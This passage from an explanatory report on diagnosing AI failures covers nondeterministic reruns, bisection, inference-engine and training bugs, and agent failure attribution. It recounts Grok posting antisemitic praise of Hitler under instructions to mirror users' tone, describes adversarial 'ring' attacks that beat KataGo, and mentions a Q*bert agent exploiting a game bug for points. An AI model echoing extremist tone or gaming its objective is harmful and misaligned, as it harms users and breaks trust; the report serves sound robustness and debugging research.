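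Turning the mode on doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the two programs by varying the batch, the way the server cut up long inputs, and its reuse of earlier calculations. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. The tests compared the raw numbers the program uses to pick a token, so a failed comparison doesn't always mean a different word. An operator who relies on such a mode should test it on the exact model and settings in use.

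*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) gives a more practical demonstration, in which a model judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. With eight senders using the server at once and batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from a quiet server. With batch invariance off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. The run took 18% longer with batch invariance on.

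An operator who doesn't want the slower mode can record more instead. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got results identical to the last bit from ordinary software by holding five things constant: the chip model, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Most operators could already list the first four. Recording the batch size adds one number per step. On servers that read new inputs and generate text in the same pass, the operator also needs to record the lengths of the other requests. The contents of those requests never affected the results, so Mara's record needn't include anything other applicants wrote.

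Cankaya found one exception. In some kernels for heavily compressed weights, the result depends on the order in which the cores finish, so the timing explanation is right for them and recording the batch size wouldn't help.

### Other reasons a rerun may disagree

Many systems deliberately make random choices. Storing the random seed makes a choice repeatable only if the server uses the seed and its arithmetic gives the same results each time. Suzuki tested 14 commercial services (seven models, each reached through two routes) by requesting a temperature of zero, the setting meant to turn off random choice. Eight rejected the setting, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a test that repeated requests with the same seeds. None of the four answers that could be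 compared from a hosted model matched the original, while all 34 from a server the researchers controlled did.

Timing can change the result when a game program searches on several processors, as Deep Blue did. Chess programs often keep a shared table of positions they have already evaluated, so what one processor finds there depends on how far the others have got. The time limit matters too. About half a minute into its search for move 37 of game 2, Deep Blue still preferred Qb6, so a rerun on a slower machine might have ended before it switched to Be4. An investigator can make the search repeatable by using one processor and stopping after a fixed number of positions, but it is then no longer the search from the game.

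The old system may also be gone. Companies that host models retire them, often at a few months' notice, and may change a model without changing its name. In Suzuki's test, one model gave the same verdict in all five runs on one day and a different verdict in all five the next day. This happened on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through another. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (2026) describes a February test of several models on medical questions. When the researchers revised the paper months later, they chose not to repeat the questions because they couldn't have told whether any differences came from an updated model or from ordinary variation.

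Keeping the weights is only part of what is needed to rerun a decision exactly. When Suzuki moved the whole process to another GPU model, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. Cankaya has written a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips to the last bit. Investigators may therefore be able to rerun a decision without the original chip, but the program has been tested on only one small language model.

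Outside data, such as Mara's credit file, also change. Even a search of the lender's own documents can return different results. Suzuki found that in one common search program, adding a document and then deleting it changed the ranking of the others, because the program had kept the deleted document in its files. *ALLMTS* (2026) compared four ways of having AI judge how urgently patients need care. The version that searched the web was the least consistent, changing its answer on 13 of 50 cases over ten runs.

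The remedy is to play back the stored replies instead of asking again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for agents and reports how often the repeated actions match the originals. Playback works until the agent does something new. If it originally looked up Mara's employer and now looks up her address, the record contains no reply for that lookup. *Attributing Agent Failures* let agents continue freely and found that 52 of 56 calls had left the original path, so there was nothing to compare them with.

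Finally, some faults disappear when debugging tools are on, as Anthropic's compiler bug did. Such tools change the machine's timing and state. NVIDIA's profiler, for example, empties the chip's caches and adjusts its clock speed to make measurements repeatable, as Cankaya notes. Both can affect which core finishes first, so a fault that depends on timing may not appear while the profiler is running. Restarting the machine can instead make an unusual result more common. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 49 of 50 runs of one model on one prompt gave identical text, and the exception was the first run after loading the model. An investigator who restarted everything before each run might have seen only the unusual text.

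### How often the decision itself changes

A different choice of words may not matter to anyone, but several studies from 2026 found that identical inputs also led to different decisions.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had AI models score the same 572 CVs for job openings seven times. With GPT-6 Luna, 5.6% of the "fit" or "not fit" labels differed from the label that CV usually got, compared with 1.7% for the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Shortlists of five were much less stable, since a candidate can lose a place when somebody else's score changes. On average, a single run with Luna left out 30% of the candidates whose average scores put them on the shortlist, and a run with Sol left out 18%. Of two smaller models that pick from fixed options instead of writing text, one never varied and the other changed 0.7% of its labels.

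In Suzuki's test of 14 commercial services, 12 changed at least one verdict over two days. In a single day, a service's verdict varied on as many as 18 of 70 prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the same documents five times against a requirement that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per meter. It answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The "satisfied" and "not satisfied" answers relied on different studies in the same document.

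Two runs can produce similar totals and still differ on individual decisions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identical runs in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 research records to keep. It kept 493 in one run and 509 in the other, but it decided 94 records differently.

Cases near a cutoff are the most likely to change when the decision is run again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a requirement and passes the answer if that probability is above 0.5. About 3% of the verdicts changed over five runs, all in cases whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Rounding can't explain Mara's refusal, because her score was 50 points below the cutoff and her formula has only a few steps.

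That argument is less safe for a model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, because one different early token can change the reasoning that follows. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 54 medical cases three times each. Its average score was unremarkable, but on one case its scores differed by 11 points out of 15.

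### How to do it, and what the result proves

An investigator who wants to rerun a disputed decision can proceed as follows:

1. Restore the recorded conditions: code, weights, settings, seed, chip model and batch sizes. Play back the stored replies from outside tools.
2. Rerun some undisputed decisions from the same day. If they don't match their records either, the restoration is probably incomplete, and the disputed result can't yet be interpreted.
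3. Rerun the disputed decision many times.
4. Report how often each result occurred, together with any condition that could not be restored.

Five matching answers show very little. As Suzuki points out, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of a different answer is still 45% after five matches. The rule of three also applies here, but its estimate of 3/n is too rough for so few runs. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 matching runs, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

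Now suppose the lender had replaced its formula with a language model, and 200 reruns of Mara's application gave 180 refusals and 20 approvals. Her chance of refusal under those conditions would be about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 85% to 93%. A lender that reran the decision only once would probably have got a refusal and reported that the rerun confirmed the original decision. The full count shows that Mara might have got the loan on another attempt, even though nothing about her had changed.

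How to read the result depends both on whether the reruns agree with each other and on whether they agree with the original:

| Reruns | Original result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The same | The recorded conditions are enough to produce it, so no passing glitch is needed to explain it |
| All the same | Different | A condition has changed, the record is wrong, or something went wrong only that once |
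| They vary | Occurs among them | Chance could have produced it, as often as the count shows |
| They vary | Never occurs in 300 runs | Its rate under these conditions is probably below 1%, so look for a condition that differs |

A match is stronger evidence when the output contains more detail. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a rerun from somebody else's record would match Mara's refusal about half the time. A match on a text of 1,000 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Cankaya suggests storing a hash of one internal result from late in the calculation. Changing the chip, kernel library or batch size usually changes the rounding in that result, so a matching hash also supports the operator's account of what it ran. A mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone lied, because a forgotten software update can also cause one.

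Even a perfect rerun only repeats the decision. Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude correctness from their definition of determinism, so a system can meet it while giving the same wrong answer every time. Mara, Tomas and Ines would all be refused again, and the three results would not show that the causes were different.

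## Finding where the fault lies

Once the lender can reproduce Mara's refusal, it can look for the root cause by changing one thing at a time until the refusal goes away. Trying changes at random could take weeks, so engineers save time by shrinking the failing case, swapping suspect parts for trusted ones, and searching the system's change history.

### Shrink, swap and bisect

Say Mara's application has 40 fields. An engineer replaces her answers in 20 of them with those of an applicant whose score is right, then scores the application again. If it still fails, the failure doesn't depend on Mara's answers in those fields, and the engineer goes on to replace half of the remaining ones. If the score is now correct, the engineer restores her answers and replaces others. To tell whether a trial fails, the engineer can again compare the score for an income of 4,000 a month from the payroll company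 with the score for 48,000 a year typed in by hand.

The smallest case that still fails is a loan of 12,000 and a payroll figure of 4,000, which anyone can work through on paper. (The engineer has to make sure that it is still the same failure. A stripped-down application can also fail because a required field is empty.)

The engineer then reruns this small case, replacing one component at a time with a trusted version, such as another machine, an older model, or data-preparation code that a second programmer wrote from the specification. Replacing the preparation code raises the score from 550 to 660, while replacing any other component leaves it at 550. It also helps to do the reverse and put the suspect code into an otherwise trusted system. If the score drops to 550, that code can cause the failure by itself.

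The engineer can search the code's history to find when the fault was introduced. Suppose the code still multiplied monthly pay by twelve in March, and programmers made 64 changes before Mara applied. *Bisection* finds the bad change in six tests, because each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible. The engineer runs the small case on the code as it stood after change 32 and gets 660, the correct answer, so the fault came later. The code after change 48 gives 550, which is wrong, and so does the code after change 40. The code after change 36 gives 660, and the code after changes 38 and 37 gives 550. Change 37 introduced the fault, because the code was still correct after change 36.

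This works only if the history is complete, covering settings, instructions, weights and chip software as well as code. If the payroll company had switched from yearly to monthly figures without telling anyone, the March version would fail on Mara's data too, and the engineer would know to look outside the lender.

### When the fault shows in one run out of twenty

Mara's fault appears every time. Now suppose it appeared in only 5% of runs, as a fault that depends on timing might. One failure still proves a version bad, but one clean run proves almost nothing. A bad version passes n independent runs with probability 0.95ⁿ. To bring that down to 1%, the engineer needs

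n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 ≈ 89.8

so about 90 clean runs before calling a version good with 99% confidence.

The risk of a mistake grows with the number of steps, but only versions that contain the fault can be misjudged. In the search above, four of the six tested versions contained it (48, 40, 38 and 37), so the chance of judging all four correctly is 0.99⁴, or 96%. If change 1 had introduced the fault, all six tested versions would have contained it, and the chance would have been 0.99⁶, or 94%. To keep the total risk below 1% whichever change introduced the fault, the engineer would need about 125 clean runs per step.

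A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to retest the version just before the change that the search identifies. Suppose version 40 contains the fault but passes its 90 runs by chance. The search then moves on to changes 41 to 48 and, if it makes no further mistake, wrongly identifies change 41 as the source. Another 90 runs of version 40 would expose the mistake 99 times out of 100.

Making the fault appear more often helps even more. If the engineer finds a case that fails half the time, seven clean runs are enough instead of 90. This is one reason to work on the small case first, and why Zhipu's engineers benefited from recreating the heavy load under which their garbled text appeared.

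### Two faults at once

Swapping one part at a time can clear a guilty component. Take an applicant with Mara's income, loan and payment history who also left the telephone box empty, so that both the unit mistake and the penalty that caught Tomas apply:

| | Penalty in place | Penalty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit mistake in place | 440 | 550 |
| Unit mistake repaired | 550 | 660 |

The cutoff is 600, so making either repair alone still results in a refusal. An engineer who looks only at decisions would conclude that neither bug matters. Looking at the scores helps, because each repair adds 110 points even though the decision stays the same. Testing every combination is safer but soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected bugs have 1,024 combinations.

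Faults can also cancel out. Suppose a manager had noticed that applicants with payroll data scored oddly low and, instead of asking why, had lowered the cutoff for them to 540. The lender would still refuse the earlier applicant with four missed payments, who would score 460 instead of 570 because of the fault. After the repair, the applicant would score 570 and get the loan. The repair would be correct, but it would expose the bad cutoff. Bisection would identify the repair as the cause, because the decisions went wrong after it. This happened at Anthropic when engineers removed a workaround that had also been hiding a compiler fault.

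After a repair, then, the lender should rerun old decisions that seemed fine as well as the one that failed.

### The code around the model: Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, two months after its "white genocide" posts, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought retired instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, and the instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Dataconomy, they included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". A chatbot that follows the second instruction will tend to answer extremist posts in an extremist tone. xAI removed the code, restructured the system and published Grok's new standing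 instructions.

The company also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is harder to accept, because on the day of the apology xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt (the standing instructions), but that there was "too much garbage" coming in from the model underneath. Musk was writing about the general difficulty of steering Grok between two extremes, so his post doesn't flatly contradict xAI's account of 7 July, but it does suggest that the model contributed.

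xAI could find out whether the fault lay in Grok's model, the retired instructions or both by sending the same users' posts to Grok's model and to another company's, each with and without those instructions. If only Grok's model praised Hitler, and only with the instructions, the failure needed both. Removing the instructions would still have been a real fix, but the model would have been partly at fault.

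The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Maginative notes that Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July, so at least two changes came shortly before the posts. And xAI stopped the posts by pausing Grok's replies, which would have worked whatever the cause.

### The software that runs the model

The *inference engine* sits below the instructions and is the program that loads a model's weights and produces its text. vLLM, mentioned earlier for its deterministic mode, is one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from the public records of five engines. About 65% made the program crash, 13% produced unexpected output, and most of the rest broke a feature, slowed the engine down or froze it. Only 1% counted as "silent errors", but that category is limited to hidden defects such as a conversion tool that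 writes a damaged model file without a warning. Many of the bugs with unexpected output would also be silent failures in the sense used here. The study probably undercounts silent failures, because it could include only bugs that somebody had noticed and reported.

The causes differ by symptom:

| Cause | All bugs | Crashes | Unexpected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality, such as a wrongly coded algorithm | 432 | 245 | 88 |
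| Environment, such as an incompatible chip or library | 301 | 237 | 15 |
| Configuration | 242 | 153 | 26 |
| Input and output, such as splitting text wrongly into tokens | 41 | 16 | 13 |
| Resources, such as memory | 37 | 22 | 3 |

Some bugs have more than one cause. An engineer investigating a crash has almost as much reason to suspect the environment as the algorithms. Algorithms account for 61% of the causes of wrong answers, so it makes sense to check them first when the system gives one.

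Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, examined 70 errors, all silent, that the developers of vLLM and SGLang had already resolved. The causes were in the engines' general code (31%), their implementations of particular models (26%), the kernels that do the arithmetic (24%) and rounding (19%). Developers built a minimal case in over 60% of the investigations and switched settings one at a time about as often. They compared the engine with another program they trusted in roughly half of the investigations, and bisected the code history in some.

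One of these errors cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard test when it ran on vLLM. Asked for the total of a food order, the model correctly answered $29 in the trusted program but $100 in vLLM, showing a tidy calculation both times. Developers spent months on wrong explanations. vLLM was limiting how far back in the text every layer of the network could look, when it should have limited only some layers.

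Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, automates the comparison. It runs the same input through the engine and the trusted program and uses a language model to match up their components. The two programs round differently, so small differences are normal. To allow for this, Ekka divides the engine's error at each component by the error that rounding alone causes in the trusted program. For example, a component's exact value might be 10.00. If the trusted program gives 10.02 in low precision and the engine gives 10.30, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. The ratio stayed below 1.5 for nearly all working components and was between 3 and 1,094 for faulty ones. Because an error carries through to every later component, Ekka identifies the first component after which the ratio stays high as the faulty one.

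On 17 known bugs, Ekka's first attempt included the faulty component among its three candidates 80% of the time, at about $30 a case. It also diagnosed four open bugs, and the developers confirmed all four. The 17 were bugs that the researchers could reproduce with reasonable effort. They left out 24 others, some because the models were too large for their machines and some because the failure needed very specific conditions. Ekka also needs a trusted program to compare with, and it is poorly suited to timing or hardware faults.

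### Faults that are over before anyone looks

A fault in training is hard to investigate because its effects are in the model's weights, and the code the lender runs today may have no bugs. Bisecting that code will not find the fault, and testing a change to the training code requires retraining the model.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent training errors. About a third came from the user's code, about a third from the training framework, and 12% each from mathematical operations and hardware. Testing the model in isolation would miss most such errors. *torchtest2* (2026) reports that its tool for such tests could in principle detect only 3 of 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had released.

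The best-documented case is BLOOM-176B, a language model that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. Some of its layers were small enough for every GPU in a group to keep a full copy, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. Because of a bug, a step that limits the size of each update ran on only the first GPU for these layers, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Training didn't crash, and the *loss*, the measure of error that engineers watch during training, looked normal. The developers noticed the bug after 10 days, while investigating something else. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced it in a small model, merging the copies raised the model's loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

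A normal loss curve is generally weak evidence that a training run is working correctly. *TTrace* (2025) warns that a buggy run and a correct one can have similar curves, and compares their intermediate values instead.

TrainCheck, a tool built by Jiang and colleagues, monitors healthy training programs, infers rules that always hold in them, and checks new runs against those rules. For example, copies of an unsplit layer must match on every GPU. TrainCheck correctly flagged 18 of 20 reproduced errors, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss and similar signals caught two. TrainCheck identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. It detected BLOOM's bug in the third step, whereas the developers had needed 10 days. It missed a run that stopped too early, because every step up to then was correct.

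### Chips that are sometimes wrong

A damaged chip can produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. It is rare on any one chip, but training runs use thousands of chips for months. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs. Hardware failed every 2.78 hours, and silent corruption caused 1.4% of the failures, which is one corruption about every eight days. Google reports one every week or two on its own chips.

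Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such chips, because a chip may fail only on one kind of operation or within a certain range of input values. Testing new chips more thoroughly wouldn't solve the problem, because only a quarter of the cases appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

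In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state of a model. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, and runs 3 and 4 were normal. The loss spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different points than in the first two. If an engineer had changed a line of code after run 2, the two normal runs that followed would have made the change look like a fix.

In another case, a corrupted count led to a crash several instructions later, and the error message pointed at the code that crashed, even though that code was correct. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers usually suspect software first and may spend weeks on it, turning to the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

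Their remedy is again a swap, with healthy chips as the trusted component:

1. Make training deterministic, so that healthy machines given the same data must agree to the last bit.
2. Split the machines into two groups, run the same data through both, and compare hashes of the results at a few points.
3. Where the hashes differ, rerun that part on the suspect machines and on healthy ones, and compare every intermediate result until the first difference appears.

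The broad comparison slows training by only 3%. Checking after every operation on all the machines would take almost eight times as long as normal running. Heavy monitoring also made two of the defective chips fail less often. ByteDance has used the method in 40 incidents, and training usually resumed within an hour. But the method works only if the fault recurs. Among the defective chips, the share of reruns that went wrong ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. Ruling out a fault that rare with 99% confidence would take about 460 million clean reruns.

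Finding the faulty chip does not show that it harmed the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that faulty chips usually computed correctly, but that some of their errors were large. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect, because some errors fade as training continues while others do lasting damage.

### Which agent made the mistake?

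When several AI agents share a task, an error can pass through many of them before anyone sees it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched the right table at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16. The mistake became visible only at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

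*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, taking 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion.

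Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The model identified the agent at fault most often when it saw the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It identified the faulty step most often when it saw the log one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

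They also tried a form of bisection, asking the model which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Unlike the lender's bisection, which relies on tests, this one relies on the model's answers, and its errors add up quickly. If each choice is right 80% of the time, all seven choices needed for a 128-step log are right only 21% of the time.

Newer models and methods do much better on the same failures:

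| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Repeated halving | Qwen3.8-Max | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

(The first row averages over two groups of systems, while the others count every failure equally. Counted that way, GPT-4o's 14.2% would be about 16%.) DeFA first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows the suspicious steps forwards and backwards before choosing the step at fault, but it chooses the wrong one in almost half the cases.

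Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on 300 failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted errors in the agents' work and so knew where they were. DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on that collection when simply shown the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original one. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Some of the experts' answers in the original collection may also be debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises this objection. It disputes the assumption that each failure has a single decisive step, and collects several annotators' views with their reasons.

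Methods that learn from labelled failures have trouble with unfamiliar systems. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes one that found the right step in 63% of failures like those it had learned from, but in only 20% of those in Who&When. It was more useful for giving hints to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose accuracy rose from 22% to 43% with them.

All these scores measure agreement with a label. Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, and neither the experts nor DeFA tested this by correcting the step and rerunning the task. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that only a rerun can establish it. One successful rerun after a correction isn't enough, because the team might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. An investigator needs many reruns with the correction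 and many without it.

For now, a language model's diagnosis of a log is best used as a guide to where to look. On the original dataset, DeFA with GLM-5.2 picked a step within three steps of the right one 72% of the time, which could save a human reader much of those 27 minutes.

### Who can carry out the search

Gu and colleagues could diagnose other people's bugs because vLLM and SGLang are public. They had the code, its history, the models and a trusted program to compare with. A user of Grok has none of these for 7 July 2025, and neither does Mara for her lender. Outsiders can compare dates and look for contradictions in what a company says, but they usually can't run the old version, so they have to trust the operator's account.

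The operator may have reasons to prefer one explanation. xAI blamed the MechaHitler posts on retired code, and because it launched a new model, Grok 4, within days of them, a fault in the model would have been much more damaging news. The explanation may still be true. An operator can also be honest and wrong, like the developers who misdiagnosed Gemma 3 for months, even though they worked in public and had every reason to find the bug.

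An account is easier to trust if it includes details that others could check. For a software fault, the operator could name the change it blames, give the smallest case that fails, and state how many runs failed with and without the change. An auditor with access to the system could then repeat the decisive test without redoing the whole search. In its public account, xAI gave a time, a duration and a type of change, but no failing case or counts.

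## When the unwanted behaviour was learned, not coded

The root cause is often something an engineer can correct, such as a line of code, a retired instruction or a damaged chip. In Tomas's case, it is the penalty for leaving the telephone box empty, which the system learned in training. Investigators then have to explain why training produced that penalty, which is harder to establish than a coding mistake and can take far more resources to test.

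### AlphaGo and move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won four. It lost game 4 after Lee's move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, wrote on Twitter that day that the program had still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

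AlphaGo relied on two trained networks. One gave each possible next move a probability, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. No computer can follow every line of play in Go, so the search spent most of its time on moves that the first network rated as likely. In a simplified version of such a search, a move that the program hasn't tried yet has the priority

P × √N

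where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has passed through the position. Suppose the program tries a move once its priority reaches 0.1. A move with a probability of 1% gets its turn after 100 passes, and a move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets its turn after a million. DeepMind's researchers later put the network's probability for Lee's move at about one in 10,000.

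That explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78, but not why it replied badly once the stone was on the board. To reply well, the program had to try the right continuations and judge the resulting positions correctly. The first network may have rated a key continuation as too unlikely, or the second may have overrated the positions it led to. An estimate of 70% fits either explanation. DeepMind could say where the game had turned and how the estimate had moved, but that doesn't show what caused the failure. DeepMind also had no faulty line of code to repair overnight, unlike Deep Blue's builders after the rook move in 1997.

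### A ring of stones

Researchers know much more about a weakness in KataGo, a free Go program that is far stronger than any opponent AlphaGo faced in 2016. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, the adversary, trained purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers stopped this with a handwritten rule about when KataGo may pass, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Programmers can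 therefore fix a learned weakness with a coded rule if somebody can state exactly what the program must not do.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version, and it found an attack that no simple rule prevents. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and eventually loses all of it.

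The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo searched very deeply. A *visit* is one step of the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the true rate in the last row could easily be 60% or 80%. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo's play.

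People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. An alarm triggered by a fall in that estimate would go off too late.

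### What is known about the cause

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information passes only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding the liberties beside each one. The count stops at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it returns to where it started and the network adds the same liberties again. It could then count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has only four, and so treat a group in danger as safe.

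Wu supported this by editing a position to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, and KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. He also tested similar positions on three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which all badly misjudged them. Other people had written and trained those programs, so a bug in KataGo's own code is a very unlikely explanation.

Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in 1,000 games, so the counting method nearly always works. Training therefore does little to push the network toward a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, but said he had no direct evidence of the algorithm inside the network.

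Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The values were fairly similar up to layer 25 and differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Extra training on ring positions changed the same places. This shows roughly where the network treats rings differently, but not that it is counting liberties there.

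If Wu's explanation was right, a different kind of network might not have the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, they built a Go program on a transformer, a network in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. The second was KataGo's own remedy of starting some training games from positions with rings. The third was more thorough: KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

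| Defence | New attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences increased the computation an attack needed. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits, but it beat the program at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% as much computation as training the program. The nine-round version had learned to beat every ring attack it had met, but it still lost to slightly different rings that a human player finds about as easy to defend against.

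In the gift attack, a separate weakness, KataGo gives up two stones in a shape where it could normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu reported in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that switching this rule on and off did not change the network's predictions for such positions, even though it changes who wins. This test needs no oracle, like the comparison of Mara's score for monthly and yearly pay, but here the output should change. Wu's best guess was that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned this exception.

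The transformer's defeat shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network, but not whether KataGo miscounts liberties in the way Wu described. Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as the likely remaining cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that builds rings.

An experiment in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, makes self-play look less essential. They trained a convolutional network on a million human games, without self-play, and it still lost about 70% of its games against Wang and colleagues' adversary when play started from positions that already contained a ring. Large rings are rare in human games too, so both kinds of training provide few examples of them, which was the other half of Wu's explanation.

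Ju and colleagues also built a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and it lost only 24% of the same games. That is an improvement against an old attack, but they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and new adversaries defeated the earlier defences. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed this kind of attack among the known imperfections of Go programs. KataGo has since released a transformer network. *Transformers are here*, by the analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings.

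### A million points in Q\*bert

KataGo's code is sound, and its weakness is in the weights. An agent that learned to play the Atari game Q\*bert is harder to classify, because it learned to use a bug somebody else wrote.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play a video game using a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, the computer made 798 slightly different copies of a network, had each play the game, and combined the weights of the 50 highest scorers. One resulting agent finished the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The game stayed on that level, the platforms blinked, and the agent collected close to a million points, compared with an earlier record of about 24,000 according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown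 to us".

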